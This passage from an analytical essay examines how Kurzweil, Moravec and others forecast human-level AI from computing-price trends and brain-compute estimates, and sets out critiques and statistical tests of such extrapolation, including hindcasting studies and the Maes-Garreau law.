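Now the growth rate itself increases exponentially and the doubling time keeps shrinking. Kurzweil calls this double exponential growth, and fitted the following curve to the twentieth-century machines:

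calculations per second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

For the year 2000, the exponent is 6 × 3.4 − 11 = 9.4, so $1,000 bought about 2.5 billion calculations per second. The appendix puts one human brain at 10^16 calculations per second and the whole human race, counted as ten billion brains, at 10^26. The exponent reaches 16 in 2023 and 26 in 2049, the years Kurzweil gives for $1,000 of computing to match one brain and the whole human race.

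These dates depend heavily on the shrinking doubling time in Kurzweil's formula, which falls from about 14 months in 2000 to 8 months in 2049. If price-performance had instead doubled every two years from its 2000 level, a $1,000 computer would match one human brain in 2044 and all human brains combined in about 2110.

Other price records give little support to the claim that the doubling time is shrinking. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, fitted trends to 20-year stretches of data on processor prices. A tenfold improvement took about 4.4 years at first (a doubling every 16 months), 8.7 years in the slowest period, the 1970s and 1980s (31 months), and 3.5 years after that (13 months). Improvement in price-performance seems to have sped up in the 1990s, but it had slowed down first, which a law of steady acceleration does not predict.

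Sandberg and Bostrom also looked at data that the economist William Nordhaus had compiled back to the 1800s. Price-performance hardly changed until about 1940, when electronic computers arrived, and grew exponentially from then on. If that is right, only the period of exponential growth is useful for extrapolation. They saw "a similar story" in Kurzweil's data, with a tenfold gain every 6.7 years, or a doubling about every two years.

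The later part of Kurzweil's curve has another problem. From 2000 onward, the 2001 essay counts the simpler calculations that neural networks use, and Kurzweil estimated that a computer can do at least 100 times as many of these as ordinary ones. By his own reckoning, this change of unit makes the curve reach any given level about six years sooner.

### Where 2029 and 2045 come from

Kurzweil's two best-known dates are 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the Singularity, the point at which technical progress becomes too fast for unaided humans to follow. He credits the word to earlier writers, including Vinge, whose 1993 forecast put the date within thirty years, by 2023.

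The 2029 date depends on more than the price curve. *A singularity q + a* (Kurzweil, 2005) puts the hardware for one brain at $1,000 by 2020, three years earlier than the appendix published the same year. Kurzweil then estimated when the software would be ready. He expected brain scans to become roughly twice as detailed every year, which would give researchers working models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s, and both the hardware and software for human-level AI by the end of the 2020s. In a later talk transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil*, however, he said he had used the price data in 1999 to predict human-level intelligence by 2029, and he did not mention the neuroscience.

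Kurzweil has also described the 2029 milestone in different ways. According to Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045*, he defined it as the year an AI passes a valid Turing test, in which judges hold written conversations and try to tell the machine from a person. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account of his ideas, quotes him as saying that by then an AI will be able to "do everything that any human being can do". The second milestone is much harder to reach because it would include physical work, such as repairing a roof.

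The date 2045 comes from a longer calculation, which AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs from the book:

1. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10^26 calculations per second.
2. The world spends $1 trillion a year on computing, which is a billion times $1,000. The computers it buys in one year can therefore do 10^35 calculations per second.
3. All living human brains together do about 10^26.
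4. The computers built in one year are therefore a billion times as powerful as all human brains combined.

Kurzweil placed the Singularity at the point when the computers built in a single year would equal a billion times all human brains. By the same reasoning, a year's computers would already equal all human brains in the early 2030s, but Kurzweil judged that this would not change human capabilities profoundly enough. AI Impacts found no reason to set the threshold at a billion. With a threshold of one, the Singularity would come more than ten years sooner. Kurzweil's date also fits the appendix poorly, because his own formula does not reach 10^26 calculations per second for $1,000 until 2049.

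The threshold has since changed, but the date is still 2045. In the Futurism interview, Kurzweil predicts that people will merge with machines and multiply their intelligence a billionfold by then. Penguin, which publishes a later book of his, advertises a millionfold increase by the same year. A threshold 1,000 times lower takes about ten fewer doublings to reach, so with yearly doubling the date should be a decade earlier, unless Kurzweil also came to expect slower growth.

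### How fast is the brain?

Each of these dates relies on a single estimate of the brain's computing power, and later research has not settled on one. The estimate depends largely on how closely the computer has to copy the brain. Kurzweil's 10^16 operations per second is for reproducing the function of each brain region. For simulating the important details of every neuron and connection, the appendix gives 10^19, which is 1,000 times higher. Bostrom reached a similar number in a 2005 postscript, based on a detailed simulation of 10,000 neurons planned by the Blue Brain project in Switzerland. At that level of detail, a whole brain would take about 2 × 10^19 operations per second.

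In a 2008 study, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed for whole brain emulation, which means scanning a particular brain and building a software copy that behaves like the original. Nobody knows how much detail the copy would need, so they made a separate estimate for each level of detail. At the coarsest level they could estimate, the computer would track the average activity of groups of neurons, which would take 10^15 operations per second. Simulating the electrical activity inside neurons would take 10^22, because the computer would have to divide the brain's cells into 10^15 small compartments and carry out 1,000 operations on each of them 10,000 times a second. Simulating every molecule would take 10^43 operations per second.

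AI Impacts (2015) instead estimated the brain's computing power from how quickly signals travel through its network of connections. A standard test for supercomputers measures something comparable. If brains and computers have the same ratio of calculation to communication, the brain performs between about 10^16 and 3 × 10^17 operations per second. The group had not investigated whether the ratios are similar.

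The most thorough review is probably Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and asked how much computing power would be enough for a computer to perform tasks as well as the brain, even if it works differently. The method he trusted most adds up the computation needed to model how neurons signal and learn, and gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. Overall, he thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough, and less than 10 percent likely that more than 10^21 is needed.

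Carlsmith gave less weight to calculations like Moravec's because it is uncertain how much computing it takes to reproduce everything a retina does, and the rest of the brain may work differently. He also discussed a result that points to much higher numbers. Beniaguev and colleagues trained an artificial neural network to predict the output of a detailed computer model of a single cortical neuron, and they needed seven layers to do it. Running a network of that size for every neuron in the brain would take about 2 × 10^21 FLOP per second. Carlsmith did not think this was strong evidence, partly because a smaller network might be enough.

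| Source | What the computer has to do | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Match the retina, scaled up to the whole brain | 10^14 |
| Bostrom, upper estimate | Simulate every neuron | 10^17 |
| *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* | Reproduce the function of each brain region | 10^16 |
| *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* | Simulate the details of every neuron and connection | 10^19 |
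| AI Impacts | Match the brain's internal communication | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | Copy a particular brain, at various levels of detail | 10^15 to 10^43 |
| Carlsmith | Perform tasks as well as a brain | 10^13 to 10^17 |

The highest figures are for copying a brain, which may take far more computing than doing the same work another way. Carlsmith's estimate is the relevant one for human-level AI, but even his range spans a factor of 10,000.

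All of these figures are for running a finished system, and training one can take far more computation. Carlsmith cites an image-recognition program that uses about 10^10 operations to classify a picture but took about 10^19 to train. Moravec had earlier suggested that factories might train robots on supercomputers 1,000 times as powerful as the robots' own processors. But the forecast for the 2020s covers only the cheap machine that runs the trained system.

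### What a thousandfold error does to the date

Suppose matching the brain takes 1,000 times as much computing as the forecaster assumed. Computing power must then double ten more times to reach that level. The table shows how many years errors of this and other sizes add to the forecast.

| Brain estimate too low by a factor of | Extra doublings | Delay if doubling takes 12 months | 18 months | 24 months |
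|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 3 years | 5 years | 7 years |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10 years | 15 years | 20 years |
| 1 million | 20 | 20 years | 30 years | 40 years |
| 1 billion | 30 | 30 years | 45 years | 60 years |

Forecasters find this reassuring because an error of a factor of 1,000, which would make an estimate useless in most kinds of engineering, moves the date by only 10 to 20 years. At the *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), Edward Rothstein suggested to Kurzweil that the brain might be many orders of magnitude more intricate than he thought. Kurzweil replied that an error of a factor of a thousand would delay the date by nine years, a million by seventeen and a billion by twenty-six. Sandberg and Bostrom similarly argued that "exact numbers are not necessary", since needing ten times as much computing would add only about five years. They are right if the question is whether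 brain-equivalent hardware will arrive this century or in a thousand years.

Critics object that the error is large compared with the length of the forecast. Bostrom's lower and upper estimates differ by a factor of 1,000. With a doubling time of 18 months, the wait from 1997 is 9 years using the lower estimate and 24 using the upper. A range this wide makes the forecast a poor guide to whether people should expect such machines during their careers.

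The reassurance also depends on a short doubling time. Kurzweil's figures of nine, seventeen and twenty-six years imply that computing power doubles every 10 or 11 months. At Moore's doubling time of two years, a billionfold error would delay the date by 60 years. At the 21-month doubling time that Epoch AI measured for recent AI chips, a thousandfold error would delay it by about 17 years.

A longer wait also makes the trend less trustworthy. If the brain estimate is a thousand times too low, correcting it adds 15 years at a doubling time of 18 months, and Bostrom was not willing to trust Moore's law any further ahead than that. Simply moving the date later assumes that the trend will last through the extra years.

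In practice, several inputs are uncertain at once, so the same method can give very different dates. Sandberg and Bostrom worked out when $1 million would buy enough computing to emulate a brain using a simple model of each neuron. The answer was 2019 if they extended the price trend for supercomputers and 2042 if they used the one for ordinary computers. If the emulation also had to include the electrical activity inside each neuron, the dates became 2033 and 2068, respectively.

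Grace showed how widely the predicted dates vary when forecasters disagree about how much computing power matches a brain. She estimated that, at 2015 hardware prices, running a brain-equivalent computer would cost $3 an hour on Moravec's figure and $1,000 an hour on Kurzweil's. It would cost between $100,000 and $1 trillion an hour at the three levels of brain simulation detail that participants in Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop had considered most plausible. Grace assumed that prices would fall tenfold every four years and calculated when each computer would become cheaper than a person paid $100 an hour. The dates ranged from 2009 to 2055, a spread she called a "half-century long haze".

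A forecast can include this uncertainty. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) drew the inputs at random many times and calculated a date from each set. The inputs included the level of detail and the budget, which ranged from $1 million to $1 billion according to the Future of Humanity Institute report on the model. The result was a spread of possible dates, with a significant chance of brain emulation before 2064 if it is feasible at all. The spread shows much more clearly than a single year, such as 2029 or 2045, how little the inputs narrow down the date.

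## Why do critics call the evidence anecdotal, and what would make it predictive?

Anecdotal evidence comes from one or a few cases that nobody chose systematically or used to test a prediction made in advance. An example is the remark that a phone outperforms a computer that once filled a room. Fifty years of transistor counts are much better evidence, because they form a measured trend whose rate other people can check. But a trend only describes the past. To find out whether it is useful for forecasting, someone has to fit it to the early data, forecast the later data and measure the error. Evidence is predictive to the extent that forecasts made from it have passed such tests.

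A forecast can prove correct without anyone knowing why. A causal model derives the outcome from the factors that produce it, so its forecast changes when those factors change. Robert Dennard's account of shrinking transistors, for example, implied that chips would run hotter once engineers could no longer lower the voltage, which extending a graph of past clock speeds would not have shown.

Few critics seem to use the word "anecdotal" for Moore's law itself. The online essay *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* applies it to the evidence that the law is reaching its limits. Most critics make the complaint in other terms. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, called the line leading to the Singularity a "simple-minded extrapolation of an existing pattern". Critics object that the trend is the history of one industry, that forecasters pick their data points afterwards,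 that nobody has given a mechanism, and that a trend in chips is used to draw conclusions about minds. Some of these are fair criticisms of Moore's law, and others only of its use in predicting AI.

### One industry's history

Nordmann accepts that Moore's law has predicted the development of chips very well, partly because manufacturers used it as a target. But he objects that believers in the Singularity extend the curve indefinitely, although the industry itself expects to reach physical limits, and then apply it to nanotechnology, biotechnology and the cognitive sciences.

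One of Nordmann's examples is the brain–machine interface, which lets people send signals to a computer directly from the brain. In 2002 people could send 2 bits per minute this way, and in 2006 they could send 40, or about five letters. Enthusiasts concluded that by 2020 such devices would be as fast as speech. Nordmann replies that sending the bits takes great concentration, which the extrapolation leaves out.

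The date that the enthusiasts chose also doesn't follow from either exponential or linear growth. A 20-fold gain in four years is a doubling every 11 months. At that pace, the devices would have matched ordinary speech, at roughly 150 words a minute, by about 2013. If they had instead gained the same number of bits every year, they would have reached only about 22 letters a minute by 2020. Two measurements are too few to tell which kind of growth is happening.

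But Nordmann's own evidence that progress has not accelerated is just as anecdotal. He compares the changes he has seen since his birth in 1956 with those his grandmother saw between the 1880s and the 1960s, including electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and the computer. One reader replied that the comparison depends on which inventions he chose. Another, expecting to agree with him, started listing the changes since about 1957 and ended up with dozens. A third pointed out that computing power had been growing exponentially since well before Moore's law, and that believers in the Singularity admit that some technologies improve slowly.

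People who defend extrapolation often rely on favourable examples too. In the online exchange *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project*, one commenter said that following a curve upwards has a shaky record. Another replied that the record is pretty good, citing Moore's law, American GDP and the spread of solar panels. A sceptic could answer with a list of trends that did not continue, but neither list would settle the question, because each side chooses its own cases.

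The history of the chip industry is the right evidence for a forecast about chips, so calling it anecdotal is a weak criticism of the chip trend itself. The criticism is much stronger against people who use the trend to predict something else. Edge's *Moore's Law*, an essay that proposes retiring the law as a model of progress, recalls that scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) told its author in 1988 that they expected the number of other computers connected to a machine to matter more than the number of transistors in it. Someone who followed only the transistor curve would have had no reason to expect the internet.

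### Choosing the points afterwards

In *Postscript Re*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2000) asked whether exponential trends are predictive models or whether people are "playing connect-the-dots" with milestones they chose arbitrarily. The question applies best to Kurzweil's claim that the time between important events keeps getting shorter, because someone has to decide which events are important. People also know more about recent history than about the distant past, so a list of milestones will probably show shrinking gaps whether or not progress has sped up.

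*Review of Kurzweil The Singularity is Near*, on the forum LessWrong, contains the accusation that Kurzweil cherry-picked his examples and ignored technologies that didn't follow his law, along with the sensible reply that this criticism is much less useful without specific cases. MIRI's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (2014) provides one. Kurzweil's 2005 book shows an exponential trend line for processor clock speeds, based on a 2002 industry roadmap, but the actual trend stopped being exponential in 2004. MIRI adds that Kurzweil is well aware of this, and that computation per dollar was still growing exponentially.

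Theodore Modis, a physicist who studies forecasting, also criticises the curves that Kurzweil draws through the data points. He argues that every natural process that seems to grow exponentially actually follows an S-curve, which levels off at a ceiling. He says that American GDP has already stopped growing exponentially, and that Kurzweil would have noticed this with a more rigorous fit.

It is hard to tell the two shapes apart early on. Suppose growth follows the standard (logistic) S-curve and has reached a fraction f of its ceiling. An exponential curve that matched it at the start is now higher by a factor of

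1 / (1 − f)

The two curves differ by 1 percent at 1 percent of the ceiling, and by 11 percent at 10 percent of the ceiling. The exponential curve isn't twice as high until the halfway point. An 11 percent gap is almost invisible on a logarithmic chart, so a forecaster whose data stopped there would see a straight line and couldn't tell that only one more factor of ten remained. Modis likewise estimates that when the curves separate, the growth still to come is about ten times what has already happened.

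But Kurzweil already expects each computing technology to level off and another to take over. Modis may be right that growth has to stop eventually, but we can't tell whether it will stop before computers match the brain without knowing where the limit is.

Critics who say the data points were chosen afterwards are partly right about the chip trend, since people have repeatedly changed what Moore's law refers to. Forecasters can avoid this problem by choosing the measure first, fitting the curve to part of the data and testing it on the rest. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of methods for extending trends, describes such a test. Zhang and colleagues fitted Moore's law to the transistor counts of processors from 1970 to 2014 and calculated a range within which later counts should fall. All the counts in their data from 2014 to 2018 fell within that range. Four years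 is a short test, and a wide range is easy to hit, but the later chips did not influence the fitted curve.

### A trend without a mechanism

In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) sort predictions by method. Causal models predict what the facts of a situation will lead to. Non-causal models extend a pattern without explaining what produces it. Someone who takes the outside view groups a case with others that look similar and assumes it will turn out the same way. The remaining methods are philosophical argument, expert judgement and non-expert judgement.

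Armstrong and colleagues call Moore's law "a highly successful non-causal model", which is both praise and criticism. A trend with a good record deserves some trust even if nobody understands it. Babylonian astronomers, for example, predicted eclipses from repeating cycles long before anyone could explain them. The risk is that conditions will change in a way the forecaster cannot notice.

Forecasts of AI usually combine several methods. In Armstrong and colleagues' analysis, Kurzweil takes the outside view when he puts biological evolution, technology and computing in the same class. He then builds a causal model of when the Singularity will arrive, which uses Moore's law as an input and relies mainly on his own expertise. Even a forecaster who says only that AI will arrive when computers reach a certain speed relies on expert judgement that this speed is enough, and more data about chips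 would not make that judgement more reliable.

Non-causal models are difficult to test by examining their assumptions, because they have so few explicit ones. Armstrong and colleagues suggest imagining that history had gone differently and asking whether the pattern would still have held. They apply this test to Robin Hanson's model, which uses the timing of past transformations, such as the arrival of farming and industry, to predict the next one. Industry could plausibly have started with the ancient Greeks, or much later if Europe had lacked coal. Anyone who accepts Hanson's model must therefore believe that such accidents hardly mattered, which most historians would find surprising.

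Moore's law does better on this test. Armstrong and colleagues found it hard to think of a reliable way to break it as long as technological civilisation survived, but they said it might depend on a free market, since Russian computers fell far behind Western ones.

That seems too generous, because Bloom and colleagues found that each doubling took more research than the last. One can easily imagine fewer people wanting calculators and personal computers, leaving chip firms unable to afford so much research. The test therefore reveals another hidden assumption, that investment in chips keeps growing.

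The result is much worse for a forecast that uses the chip curve to date human-level AI. Suppose researchers had given up on neural networks for good in the 1990s. People would still have bought graphics chips for video games, so the curve might have looked much the same for a long time, but AI would presumably have developed quite differently. The forecaster would still have had to predict the same year.

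The lack of a full mechanism is a fairly mild criticism of the chip trend, which has continued for decades. It is a more serious objection to the predicted dates for human-level or sentient machines, which have neither a mechanism nor a long record of success.

### Chips and minds

Critics' last objection is that progress in chips does not establish progress in intelligence. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016) agrees that Moore's law has predicted transistor counts with reasonable accuracy since 1975, but argues that speed alone does not bring intelligence. Adapting a comparison from Vinge, he says that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. Walsh nevertheless expected superhuman intelligence within 30 or 40 years.

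Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, call the usual argument "Moore's law hence AI". They distinguish achievements that need only "grind", meaning hard work and money, from those that need an insight nobody has had yet. People can predict the first kind fairly well, but the second kind is very hard to date. Moore's law is perhaps the ultimate example of grind, because the efforts of thousands of engineers average out to a steady rate. Their example of a problem that needs insight is the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that was still open when they wrote. They note that mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve a major problem.

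If building human-level AI needs only steady work and no new insights, a hardware trend could be a good guide to when it will happen. Armstrong and Sotala complain that forecasters often don't show that steady work is enough. They make an exception for whole brain emulation, whose supporters give convincing reasons to think that it mostly requires better scanning, modelling and computing.

The charge that the evidence is anecdotal is the most serious of the four against predicted dates for human-level or sentient AI, because even a perfect forecast of chips would not answer it. The charge does not weaken Moore's law as a claim about chips.

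### An anecdote that failed its test

Critics also have a favourite anecdote about the people who make these forecasts. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, gave a talk called "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea". She had looked for everyone who had publicly predicted that people would download their consciousness into computers, and compared the predicted dates with the years in which the predictors would turn seventy. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, the years matched for all of them.

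Kevin Kelly retold the story in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, a post on his blog The Technium, and noted that Maes had not kept the data. He collected predictions of the Singularity himself and found that about half the predictors expected it before they died, assuming they lived to 100. He proposed the Maes–Garreau law, named after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, which states that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the lifetime of the person making them. His own count falls short of this, since it found only about half, even with a generous assumption about lifespan. Still, the story is memorable, and it suggests that forecasts of AI are wishful thinking.

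Armstrong and Sotala checked the idea against a much larger set of predictions. Two researchers had systematically searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint when the predictor had given a range. The predictor's life expectancy could be estimated for 55 of them. Only 12 of these 55 predictions, or 22 percent, fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly over the 30 years before and after the expected death, about 17 percent would have fallen that close.

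This tests a narrower law than Kelly's. Kelly's law requires only that the predicted date come before the predictor's death. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports another check, on a later version of the same data. If people predicted that AI would arrive just in time to save them from death, older people should predict a shorter wait. The correlation between age and predicted wait was practically zero (−0.017).

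AI Impacts adds that the Maes-Garreau law might still hold for predictions of mind uploading, which would save the predictor's life more directly than AI would. Maes originally studied such predictions, but nobody can check what she found without her data.

A better criticism of predicted AI dates is that they disagree widely. According to Armstrong and colleagues, the 95 predictions have a standard deviation of 26 years, even excluding those beyond 2100, and show no sign of converging. More than a third put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made.

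The 2012 paper also mistakenly reported that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable predictions. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced the finding to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her. They had published their data, so others could check and correct their work, which was impossible with Maes's talk.

### Testing trends on many technologies

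To learn whether extending trends works in general, researchers need a large set of technologies not chosen for their good results. For *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues gathered cost and production figures for 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy sources. They included all the data they could find that covered at least ten years without a gap and used the same unit throughout.

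They tested six formulas by a method called hindcasting. The researcher pretends to be in some past year, fits a formula to the data available by then, forecasts the cost in a later year and compares the forecast with what really happened. Two of the formulas matter most here. The generalised form of Moore's law makes cost fall exponentially with time t:

cost = B × e^(−a × t)

Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aeroplanes in 1936, makes cost depend on x, the total number of units produced so far:

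cost = B × x^(−w)

The researcher estimates the constants B, a and w from the data. Wright's law is closer to a causal model than Moore's law because it attributes falling costs to what manufacturers learn by making things. If production stopped, costs would stop falling under Wright's law but would keep falling under Moore's law, which depends only on time.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law did almost as well because production of most technologies also grew exponentially. If x grows at a rate g, the two formulas give the same costs whenever w = a / g. Solar panels, for instance, have become about 10 percent cheaper each year while production has doubled roughly every three years. Their cost has therefore fallen by about a quarter every three years, which a forecaster can attribute to either the passage of time or the doubling of production.

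The two laws would give different predictions if production suddenly sped up or slowed down, but Nagy and colleagues had no suitable cases to test this. The laws also provide little check on each other. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), a follow-up, found that when one makes a large error, the other usually makes a similar error in the same direction.

Nagy and colleagues found that many technologies, including beer production, improve exponentially, though more slowly than computers. This answers part of the complaint that Moore's law is one industry's history. It also contradicts Bill Gates, who once said that exponential improvement is rare and that computing had spoiled people into expecting it.

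The researchers also found that a curve can fit past data closely and still forecast poorly. A formula by Nordhaus, which combines time and production, matched the data it had been fitted to but made large errors on later data, and they removed it from the final comparison. They warned that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over short periods, since information technology seems to have improved faster than exponentially over long ones.

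### How fast forecast errors grow

A forecast is much more useful if people know how wrong it is likely to be. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) derived a formula for how quickly forecast errors should grow and compared it with thousands of hindcasts.

The researchers started with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. The 13 they dropped include crude oil, which showed no clear trend, and nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. Exponential improvement is therefore common but not universal. The filter also used the whole record of each technology, including years that the hindcasts treated as unknown. This probably made the forecasts look somewhat better, because a technology whose costs fell at first and then rose might not have passed.

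Farmer and Lafond treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + shock

The drift μ is the average yearly change, which is negative when the technology gets cheaper. The shock is a random number that differs each year, and K is its standard deviation, or typical size. Suppose a shortage makes a product unusually expensive one year. Someone who fits a straight trend line assumes the price will return to the line. In a random walk, next year's change starts from the new, higher price, so the effect of the shock remains and later shocks add to it.

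To make a forecast, Farmer and Lafond take the latest cost and extend the average of the last m yearly changes. If the forecast looks τ years ahead, its typical error on the logarithmic scale is

K × √(τ + τ²/m)

The first term under the root, τ, comes from shocks that will accumulate before the forecast date, so collecting more past data can't reduce it. The second term, τ²/m, comes from small errors in estimating the drift. Their effect grows with every year of the forecast, but a longer record reduces it.

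Farmer and Lafond tested this with m set to 5, which let them make 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, probably because good and bad years tend to come in runs. When they let 63 percent of each year's shock carry over into the next year's change, the predicted errors matched the real ones well. They had chosen 63 percent to get the best match, but that single value worked across all the technologies and almost every horizon.

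The forecasts showed no significant bias up to 11 years ahead. Further out, progress tended to be a little slower than predicted, although fewer technologies had records long enough to test this. By contrast, *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* describes a comparison for six energy technologies in which forecasts from experts, Moore's law and Wright's law all tended to underestimate how fast costs would fall.

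### From an error to a number of years

The formula can be used to work out how many years early or late a forecast of transistor prices is likely to be. Farmer and Lafond have 38 years of transistor data, or 37 yearly changes. The drift is −0.50, which means that the price fell by 39 percent a year, or by half about every 17 months. The shocks have a typical size of 0.24. For a forecast 20 years ahead, the calculation is:

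1. The square root of 20 + 20²/37 is 5.55.
2. Multiplying by 0.24 gives a typical error of 1.33 on the logarithmic scale.
3. Allowing for runs of good and bad years raises this by about 36 percent, to 1.81.
4. The logarithm of the price falls by 0.50 a year, so an error of 1.81 is equivalent to 3.6 years.

The price would therefore typically reach the level forecast for year 20 three or four years early or late. The same calculation for other horizons gives the following errors.

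| Years ahead | Typical error in price | Typical error in time | Range covering about 95% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | factor of 3 | 2.3 years | 5 years either way |
| 20 | factor of 6 | 3.6 years | 7 years either way |
| 30 | factor of 11 | 4.8 years | 10 years either way |

These are good results for such long forecasts, even though a sixfold error would be enormous in most businesses. They depend on a long record. With only six years of data, the typical error in a 20-year forecast would be more than six years.

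Transistors are also unusually predictable. Across the 53 technologies, those that improved faster tended to have larger shocks. A typical technology with the transistor's drift would have shocks of about 0.40, compared with the transistor's 0.24, and a 20-year forecast for it would typically be wrong by six years. The transistor's shocks may have been smaller because chip makers were aiming at a shared schedule.

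The chip trend is thus the best-tested part of a forecast of thinking machines, and probably not the main source of error. Carlsmith's estimates of the brain's computing power span a factor of 10,000, and transistor prices falling at the same rate would take about 18 years to drop by that factor.

No one can run a similar test on predictions of human-level AI, because hindcasting needs many past outcomes and the arrival of human-level AI is a single event. Armstrong and colleagues point to research showing that experts judge well on repeated tasks with quick feedback, and badly on unique tasks where feedback takes decades. Predicting human-level AI 30 years ahead is a task of the second kind.

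Forecasters can partly get around this by predicting smaller steps. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Ege Erdil (2025) describes two common ways to forecast AI. One is to extend the trend in what AI systems could do in the past, and the other is to reason from basic facts, such as the resources the brain uses and how much training data exists for a task. The first method can be hindcast if someone has measured AI's abilities the same way for long enough. The second is closer to a causal model, but it still needs a record of successful predictions.

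To use Moore's law to predict progress in AI, a forecaster would have to show that past increases in computing power predicted how well machines did on particular tasks. The forecaster would also have to choose the tasks and write down the predictions before seeing the results.

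## Does enough computing power bring human-level intelligence?

Moravec tried to provide some of this evidence in 1998. Besides the retina calculation, his essay gives a short history of AI in which programs improved when researchers got faster computers and stalled when they did not. If he was right and the pattern continues, human-level AI should arrive soon after brain-equivalent hardware. If progress also stalled because researchers lacked the right ideas, knowing when the hardware will arrive is much less useful for predicting human-level AI.

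### Moravec's history of AI

The most detailed record comes from robot vision, Moravec's own field. By his account, a computer at 1 MIPS could track a white line. At 10 MIPS it could follow complex grey patches in an image, as cruise missiles do, and at 100 MIPS it could follow a road. Programs that read printed text developed in a similar way. Good ones appeared in the late 1980s, when common computers reached 10 MIPS. They used hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Above 100 MIPS, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples.

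Moravec thought slow machines also explained AI's long record of disappointment. Between 1960 and 1990 computers became 100,000 times as powerful, but those running AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS. The few AI laboratories of the 1950s had used the largest computers of the day. Then early reasoning and translation programs did poorly, funding tightened, and the number of research groups grew. As computing got cheaper, laboratories bought more machines at lower prices instead of faster ones. A machine with a good fraction of 1 MIPS cost a few million dollars in the 1960s, while a 1 MIPS workstation cost about $10,000 in the mid-1980s.

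By 1990, 1 MIPS cost $1,000, and researchers had no need to buy anything cheaper. The power available to a single AI program then doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. Programs began to recognise speech and translate languages. In 1996 a program called EQP proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. It ran for five weeks at 50 MIPS, and would have taken almost five years at 1 MIPS.

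Chess was the main exception to the long stall, because computer companies lent chess programmers their fastest machines for the publicity. The first full chess program, in 1958, "played atrociously". Moravec attributed the progress between that program and Deep Blue to a few good ideas, better tuning and, above all, a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences a machine could examine. Chess is his best evidence, because chess programmers had faster computers than other AI researchers in the same decades and made steadier progress.

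However, Hanson (1998) pointed out in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* that the examples are not a fair sample. Many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech because they thought computer speed limited progress there. They worked instead on problems where they thought progress depended on how much their programs knew. If they were right, faster machines would not have helped much with those problems.

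Moravec replied that these researchers had made a "giant mistake" by trying to copy only conscious thought. He argued that most human intelligence is unconscious and that reproducing it takes enormous computing power and terabytes of knowledge. Hanson asked whether researchers would acquire that knowledge as fast as hardware improved. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would matter if a few researchers suddenly got vastly more computing power, but he still called computer power "the pacing factor for AI".

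Moravec's own experience also suggests that a computer's rated speed is useful only to someone who has a program that suits the machine. A few AI laboratories had a very fast computer, the Connection Machine, with 4,096 small processors. In 1992 Moravec tried half a dozen ways of running his robot program on one, but he never got more than about 40 MIPS, only twice the speed of his desktop computer, because the processors took too long to exchange data.

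Moravec's history makes a good case that many AI programs needed faster computers. It does not show that faster computers were enough, since someone also had to write EQP and think of letting programs learn typefaces from examples.

### Nobody knew what program to run

Moravec's adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, believed that computers were already fast enough for human-level AI. According to *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he thought the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, and joked that it would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. Nobody can predict when such breakthroughs will come from trends in chip prices.

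Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made a similar objection to Kurzweil's date of 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarizes their argument that human-level AI requires software as well as hardware, and that there are three ways to get the software: understand the brain in detail, copy one, or build something equivalent from scratch. *The Singularity Isn’t Near* (Allen and Greaves, 2011) argued that Kurzweil's timetable would need "a massive acceleration of our scientific progress" in understanding the brain. Allen and Greaves expected progress to slow instead because of what they called the complexity brake: the more scientists learn about a complicated natural system, the more special cases they discover.

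In *Kurzweil Responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen cited only the 2001 essay and ignored the arguments in his later book. He also argued that software improves exponentially. His example was a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about one minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000.

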